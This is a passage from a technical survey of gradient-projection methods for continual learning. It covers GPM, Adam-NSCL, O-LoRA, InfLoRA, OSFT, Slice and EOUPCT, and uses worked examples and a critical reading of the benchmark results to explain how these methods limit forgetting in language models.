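Gradient Projection Memory keeps each layer's weight updates orthogonal to that layer's old inputs. If they are exactly orthogonal, the method doesn't need to assume small steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, prove this for updates from any optimizer. They also note that there may be no directions exactly orthogonal to all the old inputs, because real inputs usually spread at least a little into every direction.

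Their method, Adam-NSCL, therefore allows weight changes in directions where the old inputs are small. In an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, these directions held less than 5% of the inputs' total squared length at every layer. That remainder can still cause forgetting. Suppose an old input is $(1, 0.1)$ and the method protects only the direction $(1, 0)$. The method allows a weight change of $(0, 1)$, but this changes the old output by 0.1 and raises half the squared error from 0 to 0.005. Doubling the weight change quadruples that error to 0.02.

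In *PLATE*, Cosentino (2026) proves a general version under an assumption that links the loss's curvature to changes in the outputs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest first-order change in old outputs that any permitted update of length 1 can cause. Then some permitted update of length $\rho$ raises the old loss by at least a constant times $\rho^2\varepsilon^2$, up to higher-order terms. The theorem shows only that such an update exists, but the results of Peng and colleagues suggest that training tends to move in harmful directions.

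They also measured this with Adam-NSCL, where projection reduced the curvature ratio from about 1,000 to about 100. To reduce it further, they added a second projection, backGP, which keeps updates orthogonal to the old gradients with respect to each layer's outputs. They tested it on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks with a modern network and a regulariser that helps it learn new tasks. Gradient Projection Memory alone ended at 77.6% accuracy with a backward transfer of −14.9 points, and adding backGP raised these to 89.8% and −0.35 points. With backGP, the network learned each new task slightly less well, at 90.1% instead of 92.5%.

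There are other ways to limit the second-order term. For half the squared error on one example, the Hessian is

$$H = \nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + (f - y)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

When the network fits the example exactly, the second part is zero, so an update orthogonal to the output gradient $\nabla f$ causes no first-order or second-order change in the loss. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) uses this decomposition to analyse Orthogonal Gradient Descent, which keeps updates orthogonal to output gradients from earlier tasks.

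Another approach is to move less where the old loss is steeply curved. *CGaLore* (2026), a method for adapting speech-recognition models, starts from the result that the best direction is the new gradient multiplied by the inverse of the old Hessian. If the old curvature is 100 in one parameter and 1 in another, and the new gradient is $(-1, -1)$, this direction is $(-0.01, -1)$. For the same first-order progress on the new task, it raises the old loss about 1/25 as much as the plain gradient. Large networks need an approximation, because the full Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters.

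A flatter loss also reduces forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared ordinary pretraining with a method that seeks parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, using 60-million-parameter language models and five fine-tuning datasets. At the same fine-tuning performance, the models pretrained with this method forgot less. Only those who do the pretraining can use it.

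### Adam can undo the projection

Suppose the reference gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the new gradient is $(-3, 1)$. Projection gives $(-2, 2)$, which is orthogonal to the reference. Adam then rescales each component separately. If it leaves the first unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.1, the update becomes $(-2, 0.2)$, whose inner product with the reference is −1.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step raises the protected loss by 0.18.

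The solution is to apply the projection after Adam. Adam first turns the original gradient into $(-3, 0.1)$, and projection then gives $(-1.55, 1.55)$, which leaves the protected loss unchanged to first order and still lowers the new one. Adam-NSCL uses this order. In *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, Saha and Roy (2023) trained agents on three Atari games in turn. When they passed projected gradients to Adam, the agents forgot earlier games much as they did with no protection. Applying the projection to Adam's output fixed the problem.

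Chavan and colleagues compared the options on the language model Qwen2.5 0.5B. They trained it for 60 steps to complete eight short sentences while protecting the strongest 99% of the directions in each weight matrix. Every version learned the sentences almost perfectly.

| What the method projects | Share of the weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on other sentences |
|---|---|---|
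| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and Adam's update | 0% | 3.28 |
| Adam's update only | 0% | 0.13 |

The third row shows that preventing leakage isn't enough to prevent forgetting, probably because Adam scales small gradients up to steps of ordinary size. If projection shortens the gradient first, Adam lengthens it again and the model moves far in the free directions, whereas projecting Adam's output keeps the step short. The experiment is tiny, but the differences are large.

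Projecting last has its own weakness, which is that the projected step can raise the new loss. Let the new gradient be $(-1, -2)$, with the same reference and the same rescaling. Adam gives $(-1, -0.2)$ and projection gives $(-0.4, 0.4)$. The inner product of this step with the new gradient is −0.4, so the step raises the new loss. The proof for Adam-NSCL doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the projected step never has a negative inner product with Adam's step.

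A better projection takes the rescaling into account. Adding $\tfrac{12}{11}$ of the reference to the new gradient before rescaling gives an update of about $(0.09, -0.09)$, which protects the old loss and lowers the new one. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) use a related idea in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, measuring angles with the Fisher information, which gives more weight to directions that change the model's predictions more. They test it on small image benchmarks.

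Momentum can also make an update conflict with the reference after projection. Adam averages recent gradients, each of which was orthogonal to the reference used at that step. Suppose the running average is $(-2, 2)$ and the reference then changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$. If the new projected gradient is $(0, 2)$ and the average keeps 90% of its old value, it becomes $(-1.8, 2)$, which conflicts with the new reference. Averaging doesn't cause this problem if the protected subspace never changes.

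Weight decay adds a pull towards zero that the new task's gradient doesn't contain. With weights of $(-3, 1)$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, it adds $(-0.3, 0.1)$ to the update, which conflicts with the reference $(1, 1)$ even if the new gradient is zero. The effect is usually small in fine-tuning. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, this coefficient shrinks the weights by about 1% over 10,000 steps. Switching weight decay off, as Sun and colleagues do, is an adequate fix. So is the method of Yang and colleagues, who test the complete AdamW update, including the decay term, and drop the change to any parameter where it would raise the protected loss.

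### Noise in the gradients

Training computes each gradient on a small batch, so it is noisy. Suppose two tasks' true gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5, and each batch adds noise of length 3 in a random direction. With a million parameters, the noise barely changes the inner product, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost orthogonal. But it makes both vectors about 3.2 times as long, so the measured cosine is only about −0.05, and a strong conflict looks very mild.

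Noise in the reference gradient also weakens the projection. If the noise is $s$ times as long as the true reference gradient, projection removes only about $1/(1 + s^2)$ of the harmful component. When $s = 3$, that is 10%. Averaging over 100 times as many examples reduces $s$ to 0.3, and projection then removes 92%. The number of examples needed depends on the task. Sun and colleagues tried 50 to 200 examples for each ability and found no clear benefit from the larger samples.

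A cosine close to zero is weak evidence that two tasks don't interfere. For random vectors with $d$ entries, the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.004 for the 65,536 parameters of the earlier LoRA example. About half of such pairs have a negative cosine and so count as conflicting, but projecting them changes almost nothing. Real gradients are less random, and an update almost orthogonal to the old gradient can still move the model in the directions where the old loss curves most sharply.

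### LoRA trains a product

When both of LoRA's factors change, their product $BA$ changes by

$$\Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,\Delta A.$$

The first-order rule still holds if a method computes its reference gradient over the entries of $A$ and $B$, because these are the trainable parameters. It can fail when the protected directions belong to the full weight matrix or to its inputs.

Suppose a layer with two inputs and one output has $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = 1$, and the old input is $(1, 1)$. A projected change in $A$ of $(0.1, -0.1)$ is orthogonal to that input. If $B$ also grows by 0.1, the product $BA$ goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.21, -0.11)$, and the output for the old input rises from 1 to 1.1. The harm comes from $\Delta B\,A$, because the larger $B$ amplifies $A$'s existing response to the old input.

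*AltLoRA* (2025) proposes updating one factor at a time, which removes the term $\Delta B\,\Delta A$. *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) shows that this term is higher-order, so it matters less when steps are small. Neither result solves the problem in the example.

Whether two tasks conflict can depend on how LoRA factors the same weights. The inner product of the two tasks' gradients is the sum of a part from $B$ and a part from $A$. If these are 1 and −2, the total is −1 and the tasks conflict. Doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves their product unchanged, but the two parts become 4 and −0.5, and the conflict disappears. *LoRA-TSD* (2026) proves that the full weight gradient doesn't depend on the factoring and builds a projection that doesn't either. *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) finds the closest direction to the full gradient that LoRA can follow to first order. Both methods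 address how LoRA learns, so protecting an old task would need a further constraint.

Cosentino's method avoids the problem by writing the change to the weights as $BAQ^\top$, freezing $B$ and $Q$, and training only $A$. If the columns of $Q$ are orthogonal to an old input, the output for that input stays the same whatever $A$ is, so Adam, momentum and weight decay can't change it. But Cosentino derives $Q$ from the pretrained weights without any old data, so its columns are only approximately orthogonal to the old inputs.

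### Abilities outside the reference data

A projection can work perfectly for its reference data and still harm an ability outside that data. Suppose the reference gradient is $(1, 0)$, the other ability's gradient is $(-1, 1)$, and the new gradient is $(-1, -0.5)$. The original step would have improved the other ability, because the inner product of their gradients is 0.5. Projection changes the new gradient to $(0, -0.5)$, which makes the inner product $-0.5$, so the step now harms that ability.

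Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the reference data during preference optimisation on Qwen2.5 7B. Without projection, accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 3.33% to 1.57%. With projection, accuracy was only 1.94% when the reference gradient came from helpful answers, but 3.17% when it came from truthful ones. The helpful reference did better on a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers, scoring 88.7% compared with 87.5%.

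Abilities can also overlap in ways that are hard to predict. In supervised fine-tuning, projection using a reference set of 200 arithmetic problems kept SimpleQA accuracy at 3.44%, compared with 0.79% without projection. This is encouraging, but the difference is small, the model fails almost every question either way, and the results have no error bars.

More varied reference data reduces the risk, and testing abilities outside the reference set can reveal damage that the projection did not prevent. Chavan et al. and Cosentino take the protected directions from the pretrained weights, so they don't have to choose reference data. But they have to assume that the structure of those weights shows which directions matter for the old abilities.

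## How is projection used when a language model learns one task after another?

Orthogonal Gradient Descent stores old gradients, which takes too much memory for a language model with billions of parameters, so newer methods use substitutes that need less memory. O-LoRA keeps each new adapter orthogonal to the earlier adapters. InfLoRA makes an adapter respond only to input directions that earlier tasks barely use. Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning (OSFT) changes the existing weights only along the directions with the smallest singular values. Slice projects a gradient once, before training, to choose an adapter's starting values.

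On sequences of language tasks, O-LoRA and OSFT end with much higher accuracy than ordinary sequential training. They also beat simple replay, but few experiments compare them with it, and the main comparison is uneven. The evidence for Slice is weaker.

### O-LoRA: separating the adapters

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, give every task its own LoRA adapter and freeze it when the task ends. The adapter for task $t$ adds the product $B_t A_t$ to a weight matrix. $A_t$ forms $r$ combinations of the layer's inputs, and the columns of $B_t$ are the directions in which the adapter can change the output. (The O-LoRA and InfLoRA papers use the two letters the other way round.) While training on task $t$, O-LoRA minimises

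$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_{i<t} \lVert B_i^\top B_t \rVert_F^2.$$

Each entry of $B_i^\top B_t$ is the inner product of a column of the old adapter and a column of the new one, and the penalty adds up the squares of these entries. If the old adapter has the single column (1, 0) and the new one has (0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 0.6 and its square is 0.36. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this adds 0.18 to the loss. The penalty is zero when every new column is at right angles to every old one.

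This is a penalty, not a projection, so it discourages overlap without ruling it out. The penalty also depends on the length of the columns of $B_t$. Halving $B_t$ and doubling $A_t$ leaves the adapter's effect unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the penalty can be small even when the adapters are not nearly orthogonal.

Even a penalty of zero would not guarantee orthogonal gradients. Wang and colleagues assume that an old adapter's columns capture the directions of the old task's gradients. But the adapter contains only the weight changes made while training on the old task, and changes in other directions can still harm that task. Suppose the old task's loss is $50x^2 + 50(y-1)^2$ and the pretrained model starts at (0, 0). Training moves $y$ to 1 and leaves $x$ at 0, its best value. The old adapter points along $y$, so a new adapter can change $x$ without any penalty, even though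 moving $x$ by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5.

The penalty also places no limit on $B_t A_t h$, the change the new adapter makes to the layer's output for an old input $h$. If the old adapter affects only the first output and the new one only the second, the penalty is zero, yet the second output can still change on old examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, likewise object that O-LoRA constrains weights and InfLoRA constrains hidden features, but neither works directly on the gradients.

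### How well O-LoRA retains earlier tasks

The main tests used T5-large, an older and fairly small language model. The short benchmark has five text-classification datasets, covering subjects such as news topics and product reviews, and each of its three task orders uses four of them. The long benchmark has 15 tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering yes-or-no questions. The model receives test questions without task labels. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

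| Method | Short sequence | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training of all weights | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| Sequential training of one adapter | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| Replay | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| New adapter for each task, no penalty | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| LFPT5, which replays examples it generates itself | 72.7% | 69.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Separate model for each task | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| Joint training | 80.0% | 76.5% |

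The fourth row is the most useful comparison because it differs from O-LoRA mainly in the penalty. Freezing old adapters and adding new ones accounts for much of the gain over ordinary sequential training. The penalty adds another 9.4 points on the short sequence and 8.4 on the long one.

O-LoRA's lead over replay is less informative because new adapters without any penalty also beat replay, so the lead partly reflects the use of separate adapters. Wang and colleagues write that their replay baseline fine-tuned the whole model, but also that every baseline except the prompt-based ones used LoRA. A fairer test would combine replay with a new adapter for each task. LFPT5, which trains a soft prompt (a set of adjustable input vectors) and replays generated examples, almost matched O-LoRA on the 15 tasks and beat it in one of the three task orders. For some long sequences, the O-LoRA runs also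 varied the penalty weight by task, from 0.02 to 5.

The penalty mattered more in a test on LLaMA-7B, which the researchers had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. In one task order, the model ended at 33.1% with new adapters alone, 46.7% with a single adapter trained on every task in turn, and 76.8% with O-LoRA. Larger T5 models came closer to joint training, with a gap of 3.8 points for T5-base and 1.3 for T5-XL. The adapter's rank made little difference, with T5-base scoring between 73.0% and 74.2% for ranks from 2 to 16.

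These are final accuracies, so a low one could mean either that the model forgot the task or that it never learned it well. There is also some direct evidence on forgetting. After training on a new task, the loss on old examples rose less with the penalty than without it, and the model's internal activations on those examples changed less.

On the short sequence, O-LoRA beat even separate models for each task, which suggests that later tasks benefited from earlier ones. Keeping tasks apart could limit this benefit. Wang, Han and colleagues criticise current continual-learning methods for neglecting knowledge sharing between tasks in *Soft Orthogonal Low-Rank Adaptation for Knowledge Sharing*.

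### InfLoRA: choosing the adapter's inputs

An adapter leaves an old output unchanged if $A_t h = 0$ for the old input $h$. *InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) uses this condition to choose $A_t$ before training. This applies the condition behind Gradient Projection Memory to an adapter.

1. Pass the new task's examples through the model and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $H_t$.
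2. Remove the part that lies in the old tasks' protected subspace. If the columns of $M$ are the protected directions, this gives $\hat H_t = H_t - M M^\top H_t$.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the $r$ strongest directions in $\hat H_t$, and make them the rows of $A_t$.
4. Freeze $A_t$, start $B_t$ at zero and train only $B_t$.
5. When the task ends, merge the adapter into the weights and add the task's input directions to the protected subspace.

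Suppose the old task's input is (1, 0, 0) and the new task's input is (1, 1, 0). Step 2 leaves (0, 1, 0), so the adapter responds only to the second coordinate, which the new task uses and the old task doesn't. An adapter that responded only to the third coordinate would protect the old task equally well, but it couldn't learn anything, because that coordinate is zero in the new input.

Because $A_t$ is frozen, Adam can't move the update back into protected directions, but the protection is only approximate, as in Gradient Projection Memory.

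Liang and Li tested InfLoRA on an image classifier, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They divided one dataset, ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of 200 kinds of object, into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. They also tested InfLoRA without one or both of the conditions on $A_t$. The table shows final accuracy.

| How the method chooses $A_t$ | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.5% | 56.2% |
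| From the new task's inputs only | 67.0% | 40.7% |
| Orthogonal to old inputs only | 75.9% | 68.8% |
| Both conditions (InfLoRA) | 77.5% | 71.0% |

Choosing directions that suit the new task, without removing those that matter to old tasks, worked worse than choosing at random, probably because the new task's strongest input directions are also strong in the old tasks. Most of the gain comes from keeping directions orthogonal to old inputs, and using the new task's inputs adds about 2 points. On the 20 tasks, ordinary sequential training reached 34.6% and joint training reached 81.1%.

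On CIFAR-100, InfLoRA reached 86.5%, about the same as the best competing method, which learns prompts for the image model. None of the comparisons included replay, because Liang and Li studied the case in which no old data remain. The results also don't show how well InfLoRA works on language.

*Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models* (Liang and Li, 2025) introduced GainLoRA, which multiplies each new adapter's output by a number between 0 and 1. A small gating network computes this number from the average of the prompt's token embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. GainLoRA uses Gradient Projection Memory to start the gate at zero on inputs from old tasks and keep it there, which switches the new adapter off for those tasks. The projection then has to protect only the gate, not the much larger language model. The gate can separate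 the tasks only if their average embeddings differ in some direction that the old tasks don't use.

In the reported experiments, gating improved existing adapter methods on two benchmarks of 15 language tasks each. The baselines included O-LoRA, and no method could use real or synthetic examples from old tasks.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) proposes Low-Rank Circuit Projection, which protects old inputs only in the layers that change most during fine-tuning. The reported results are too unreliable to count as evidence. The paper describes fine-tuning ten closed models, including Claude Mythos 5, with a chosen optimizer, learning rate and batch size, which would need access that outside researchers don't normally have. It also reports the same coding accuracy for Llama 4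 Scout, 35.1%, after training on mathematics and after further training on medicine.

### Sculpting Subspaces: using weak directions

Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, introduced OSFT, which adds no adapters. It splits each existing weight matrix with singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term in the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix takes the part of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and produces an output along $u_i$. OSFT freezes the terms with the largest singular values and trains the rest. It repeats the decomposition before each new task, so it doesn't have to store a growing set of directions from earlier tasks.

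If the columns of $U_h$ and $V_h$ are the frozen output and input directions, the paper gives the projected gradient as

$$\nabla_W L - U_h U_h^\top (\nabla_W L)\, V_h V_h^\top.$$

This formula only partly protects the frozen directions. Suppose $W$ is a 2 by 2 matrix with 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and OSFT freezes the first direction. The formula removes only the top-left entry of the gradient. The bottom-left entry can still change how the second output responds to the first input, which $W$ scales by 10.

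OSFT's implementation is stricter than the formula. It trains the weak $u_i$, $\sigma_i$ and $v_i$ directly and keeps the vectors orthogonal to the frozen directions, so only the bottom-right entry can change. If OSFT freezes 80% of the directions in a square matrix, the formula leaves 36% of the update's dimensions free, while the implementation leaves 4%.

The implementation projects the gradients before they reach the AdamW optimizer. Chavan and colleagues' experiment showed that this order can let part of the update back into protected directions. The paper's claim of strict orthogonality therefore holds for the gradients but may not for the steps AdamW takes.

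### How much of each layer OSFT freezes

By default, OSFT freezes the following share of the directions in a layer:

$$0.1 + 0.7\, I.$$

$I$ is the layer's importance, scaled to average 1 across layers. It comes from the cosine similarity between the layer's inputs and outputs on about 500 examples from the previous task. A high similarity suggests the layer mostly passes information along, and the method protects such layers more. The method freezes 66% of a layer's directions when its importance is 0.8, 80% when it is 1, and 94% when it is 1.2.

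A second version needs no old data. For task $i$ of $n$, it freezes the strongest $(i-1)/n$ of the directions. With eight tasks, it freezes nothing during the first and 87.5% during the last, which leaves an average of 56% trainable across the tasks. Nayak and colleagues also give 56% for OSFT in a chart of results on the eight-task TRACE benchmark, so those runs probably used this version. If so, nothing protected the original model while it learned the first task.

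OSFT assumes that old tasks make little use of the weak directions. The researchers checked this on one matrix in Granite 8B, an IBM language model. They fed in data from a task the model had already learned and measured the output along each direction, leaving out the singular values. The average sizes for the three strongest directions were 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8, and the rest mostly declined from there. This supports the assumption for that matrix but doesn't show that it holds throughout the model.

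Accuracy depends heavily on how much of each layer OSFT freezes. On the short classification benchmark, LLaMA-2 7B reached 79.6% with the default settings. Halving both constants that set the frozen share cut this to 51.5%, and raising them to freeze at least 70% of every layer cut it to 48.0%. Even moderate changes lowered accuracy by about 4 to 8 points. Without the constraint that keeps the trainable directions orthogonal to the frozen ones, accuracy fell to 31.2%.

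### Does OSFT forget less than O-LoRA?

On T5-large, OSFT reached 75.9% on the short sequence and 71.3% on the 15 tasks, compared with 75.8% and 69.6% for O-LoRA. Nayak and colleagues used the same figures for O-LoRA and replay as the O-LoRA paper, so the small differences may partly reflect training settings. The LLaMA results aren't directly comparable, because O-LoRA's 76.1% came from the first LLaMA model and OSFT's 79.6% from LLaMA-2.

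TRACE is harder, with tasks that include programming, mathematics and text in several languages. The next table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The last column is calculated from the other two and shows the average accuracy across tasks, with each task measured just after the model learned it.

| Method | Final accuracy | Backward transfer | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training of all weights | 23.0% | −8.3 | 30.3% |
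| Sequential training of one adapter | 9.2% | −24.6 | 30.7% |
| O-LoRA | 41.3% | −6.2 | 46.7% |
| OSFT | 48.4% | −7.1 | 54.6% |
| Joint training | 52.3% | – | – |

OSFT ended 7.1 points ahead of O-LoRA, but it forgot slightly more. Its advantage came from learning the new tasks better, perhaps because it can change more of the model. The paper's summary describes forgetting as near-negligible, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 7.1 points.

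Repeating the decomposition may contribute to this forgetting. For example, if a new task raises a singular value from 1 to 2 while the frozen ones are around 10, the next decomposition still ranks that direction as weak, so a later task may overwrite it.

The TRACE chart also includes replay with 5%, 10% or 15% of the old data stored. Nayak and colleagues report that OSFT gave the best combination of learning and retention. This comparison is a better test of replay than the copied T5 figures, because the researchers ran all the methods on the same model and tried several settings for each.

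The effects on other abilities were mixed. After the eight tasks, the model's score rose from 46.6 to 47.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 23.5 to 35.8 on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. But its score fell from 26.1 to 7.7 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 40.2 to 34.2 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The OSFT model won 24% of its instruction-following comparisons with the original model and lost 20%, while the replay model won 10% and lost 72%.

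On safety, the OSFT model won 18% of comparisons with the original model and lost 4%, while the replay model won none and lost 12%. In a different experiment, Mistral-7B was trained first on safety and then on another task. Its safety score fell from 93.1 to 71.8 with OSFT and to 63.4 with Lottery Ticket Adaptation, which trains only a sparse selection of weights. OSFT seems to reduce the loss of safety training in this case, but it doesn't prevent it.

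### Slice: one projection before training

O-LoRA, InfLoRA and OSFT constrain the model throughout training. Pasquali, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning*, instead use projection once per task, to set an adapter's starting values. Their method, Slice, computes a gradient $G_{\text{new}}$ on the new task and a gradient $G_{\text{old}}$ on a sample from all earlier tasks. It then combines them:

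$$\tilde G = G_{\text{new}} - c\,\frac{\min(G_{\text{new}}\cdot G_{\text{old}},\, 0)}{\lVert G_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}\,G_{\text{old}}.$$

At $c = 1$ this is PCGrad's projection of the new gradient, and at $c = 0$ it changes nothing. In the earlier example, full projection turned (3, 0) into (1.5, 1.5). Setting $c = 0.5$ instead gives (2.25, 0.75), which removes half of the conflict.

Slice applies singular value decomposition to $\tilde G$ and uses the $r$ strongest output directions as the columns of $B$ and the next $r$ input directions as the rows of $A$. It then rescales both matrices and subtracts their product from the frozen weights, so the model's outputs are unchanged when training starts.

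Taking the two matrices from different parts of the decomposition seems odd, but the first training step helps to explain it. Ignoring scale factors, a small step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$-\eta\left(B B^\top G_{\text{new}} + G_{\text{new}} A^\top A\right).$$

If the tasks don't conflict, $G_{\text{new}} = \tilde G$. The first term covers the strongest $r$ components of the gradient, and the second covers the next $r$. If the tasks do conflict, training still uses the unprojected $G_{\text{new}}$, and even the first step can raise the old loss. Slice can therefore steer training away from conflict, but it doesn't guarantee, even to first order, that the old loss won't rise.

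Pasquali and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on six sequences. Two were ordinary sets of text-generation tasks, G1 and G2, and one was a six-task version of TRACE. They built the other three by searching 1.37 million five-task combinations for the ones whose gradients conflicted most. The most informative baseline is LoRA-GA, which sets an adapter's starting values from the new task's gradient in the same way but doesn't take the old tasks into account. LoRAM starts from fixed directions that don't depend on any task. The scores below are averages over all tasks at the end of training, with rank 64 and $c = 1$.

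| Sequence | Ordinary LoRA | LoRAM | LoRA-GA | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| G2 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| TRACE, six tasks | 10.3 | 8.9 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Conflicting tasks 1 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 17.6 | 29.5 |
| Conflicting tasks 2 | 25.1 | 31.6 | 16.5 | 14.2 |
| Conflicting tasks 3 | 4.3 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 16.6 |

Slice beat ordinary LoRA on four task sequences, but LoRA-GA, which does no gradient surgery, achieved most of the same gain. The projection made a large difference on only one sequence, where it added 11.9 points. On the second conflicting sequence, Slice had the lowest score of the four methods, and its forgetting was 9.8 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary LoRA.

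The benefit also changed with the adapter's rank. At rank 128, Slice was about 1 point behind LoRA-GA on the first conflicting sequence and 8.6 points ahead on the third. Each task had at most 64 test examples, so some of this variation may be noise. The results don't support Pasquali and colleagues' description of the improvement as consistent.

Their experiments didn't include O-LoRA, InfLoRA or replay. They reasonably present Slice as an addition to methods that constrain training, but they didn't test such a combination. Replay is the most important omission because Slice needs examples from the old tasks whenever a new one begins, and a trainer who has those examples could also mix them into the training data.

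## Does projection preserve the general abilities learned in pre-training?

Projection can preserve much of what a language model learned in pre-training, but it needs a stand-in for the pre-training data, which the trainer usually doesn't have. One recent method, EOUPCT, has the original model generate this stand-in. It reduces forgetting on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 70% compared with ordinary LoRA. It isn't clear how much of this reduction comes from projection, because the method also trains the model to stay close to the original. Changing the learning rate or the optimizer has also prevented much of the forgetting without a stand-in, but the main experiments on these changes don't include projection.

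*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 percentage points on general capabilities after fine-tuning. In one case, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy on mathematics from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about how to format its answers.

### Nothing obvious to protect

A trainer who teaches a model several tasks in turn can store gradients or input directions as each task ends, but pre-training ended before the trainer received the model. Most developers keep some or all of their pre-training data private, and the gradients are unavailable too. Pre-training text is also so varied that an update could harm many separate abilities without conflicting with the average gradient, a weakness A-GEM has on a smaller scale.

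Some earlier methods avoid this problem by using a small set of general examples, and others take the protected directions from the pretrained weights. EOUPCT instead uses the original model to generate text that resembles its training data.

### How EOUPCT builds a reference gradient

Wang and colleagues introduced EOUPCT in their 2026 paper on unknown pre-training gradients. It uses two losses. $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task. $L_{\text{pre}}$ is a distillation loss, which measures how far the current model's internal representations of a generated text have moved from the original model's.

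1. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ of $L_{\text{new}}$ on a batch from the new task.
2. Give the original model a soft prompt of adjustable vectors and let it generate a few tokens, typically 16 or 32. Ordinary generation picks one token at a time, so the result has no slope with respect to the prompt. EOUPCT passes on a weighted average of the vectors for the 50 likeliest tokens, which does have a slope.
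3. Take a trial step against $g_{\text{new}}$ and adjust the soft prompt to make $L_{\text{pre}}$ as large as possible after that step. This steers generation towards text on which the new task would change the model most. A penalty discourages the prompt from finding the same reference gradient as it did for earlier tasks.
4. Return to the actual weights and compute the gradient of $L_{\text{pre}}$ there. This is the reference gradient, $g_{\text{pre}}$.
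5. Remove from both gradients any component along the stored gradients of earlier fine-tuning tasks, one for each task.
6. If $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{pre}}$ still conflict, project $g_{\text{new}}$ against $g_{\text{pre}}$.
7. Add $g_{\text{pre}}$ to the result and step against the sum.

At the start of fine-tuning, the current and original models are identical, so $L_{\text{pre}}$ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Projection therefore can't protect anything until the model has moved a little, as with any well-learned task. The search in step 3 still works, because the trial step moves the model away from the minimum.

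Because of step 7, EOUPCT does more than projection. In the running example, $g_{\text{new}} = (3, 0)$ and $g_{\text{pre}} = (-1, 1)$, with a learning rate of 0.1. Projection alone gives (1.5, 1.5), which lowers the new loss by 0.45 and leaves the distillation loss unchanged. EOUPCT adds $g_{\text{pre}}$ to this result and gets (0.5, 2.5), which lowers the new loss by only 0.15 but also lowers the distillation loss by 0.2.

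This update equals $g_{\text{new}} + 2.5\,g_{\text{pre}}$. Adding the gradients without projection would give the distillation loss a weight of 1. EOUPCT is therefore similar to a KL penalty whose weight increases when the gradients conflict. The weight can become too large. For example, if $g_{\text{pre}}$ were (−2, 2), the update would be (−0.5, 3.5), and the new loss would rise by 0.15.

### How much does EOUPCT forget?

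Wang and colleagues used rank-4 LoRA to fine-tune six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each model learned 15 tasks in three orders. The tasks came from SuperNI, a collection of language tasks such as summarisation, sentiment analysis and question answering. The researchers then tested the models on nine MMLU subjects in three groups. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost compared with the originals, averaged over the three orders.

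| Model and subjects | LoRA | O-LoRA | EOUPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, science | 11.5 | 10.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, humanities | 13.9 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, other | 12.8 | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Average of six models, science | 6.1 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Average of six models, humanities | 9.8 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Average of six models, other | 8.4 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

O-LoRA, which discourages overlap between the adapters for different tasks, helped only a little. This makes sense because its loss protects earlier fine-tuning tasks and has no term for pre-training. EOUPCT caused less forgetting than any of the five competing methods for every model and group of subjects.

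This protection doesn't seem to have made the new tasks harder to learn. Just after learning each task, Gemma2-9B scored an average of 58.7 with LoRA and 58.8 with EOUPCT. These averages come from adding each method's forgetting back to its final score, and the scores measure overlap with reference answers.

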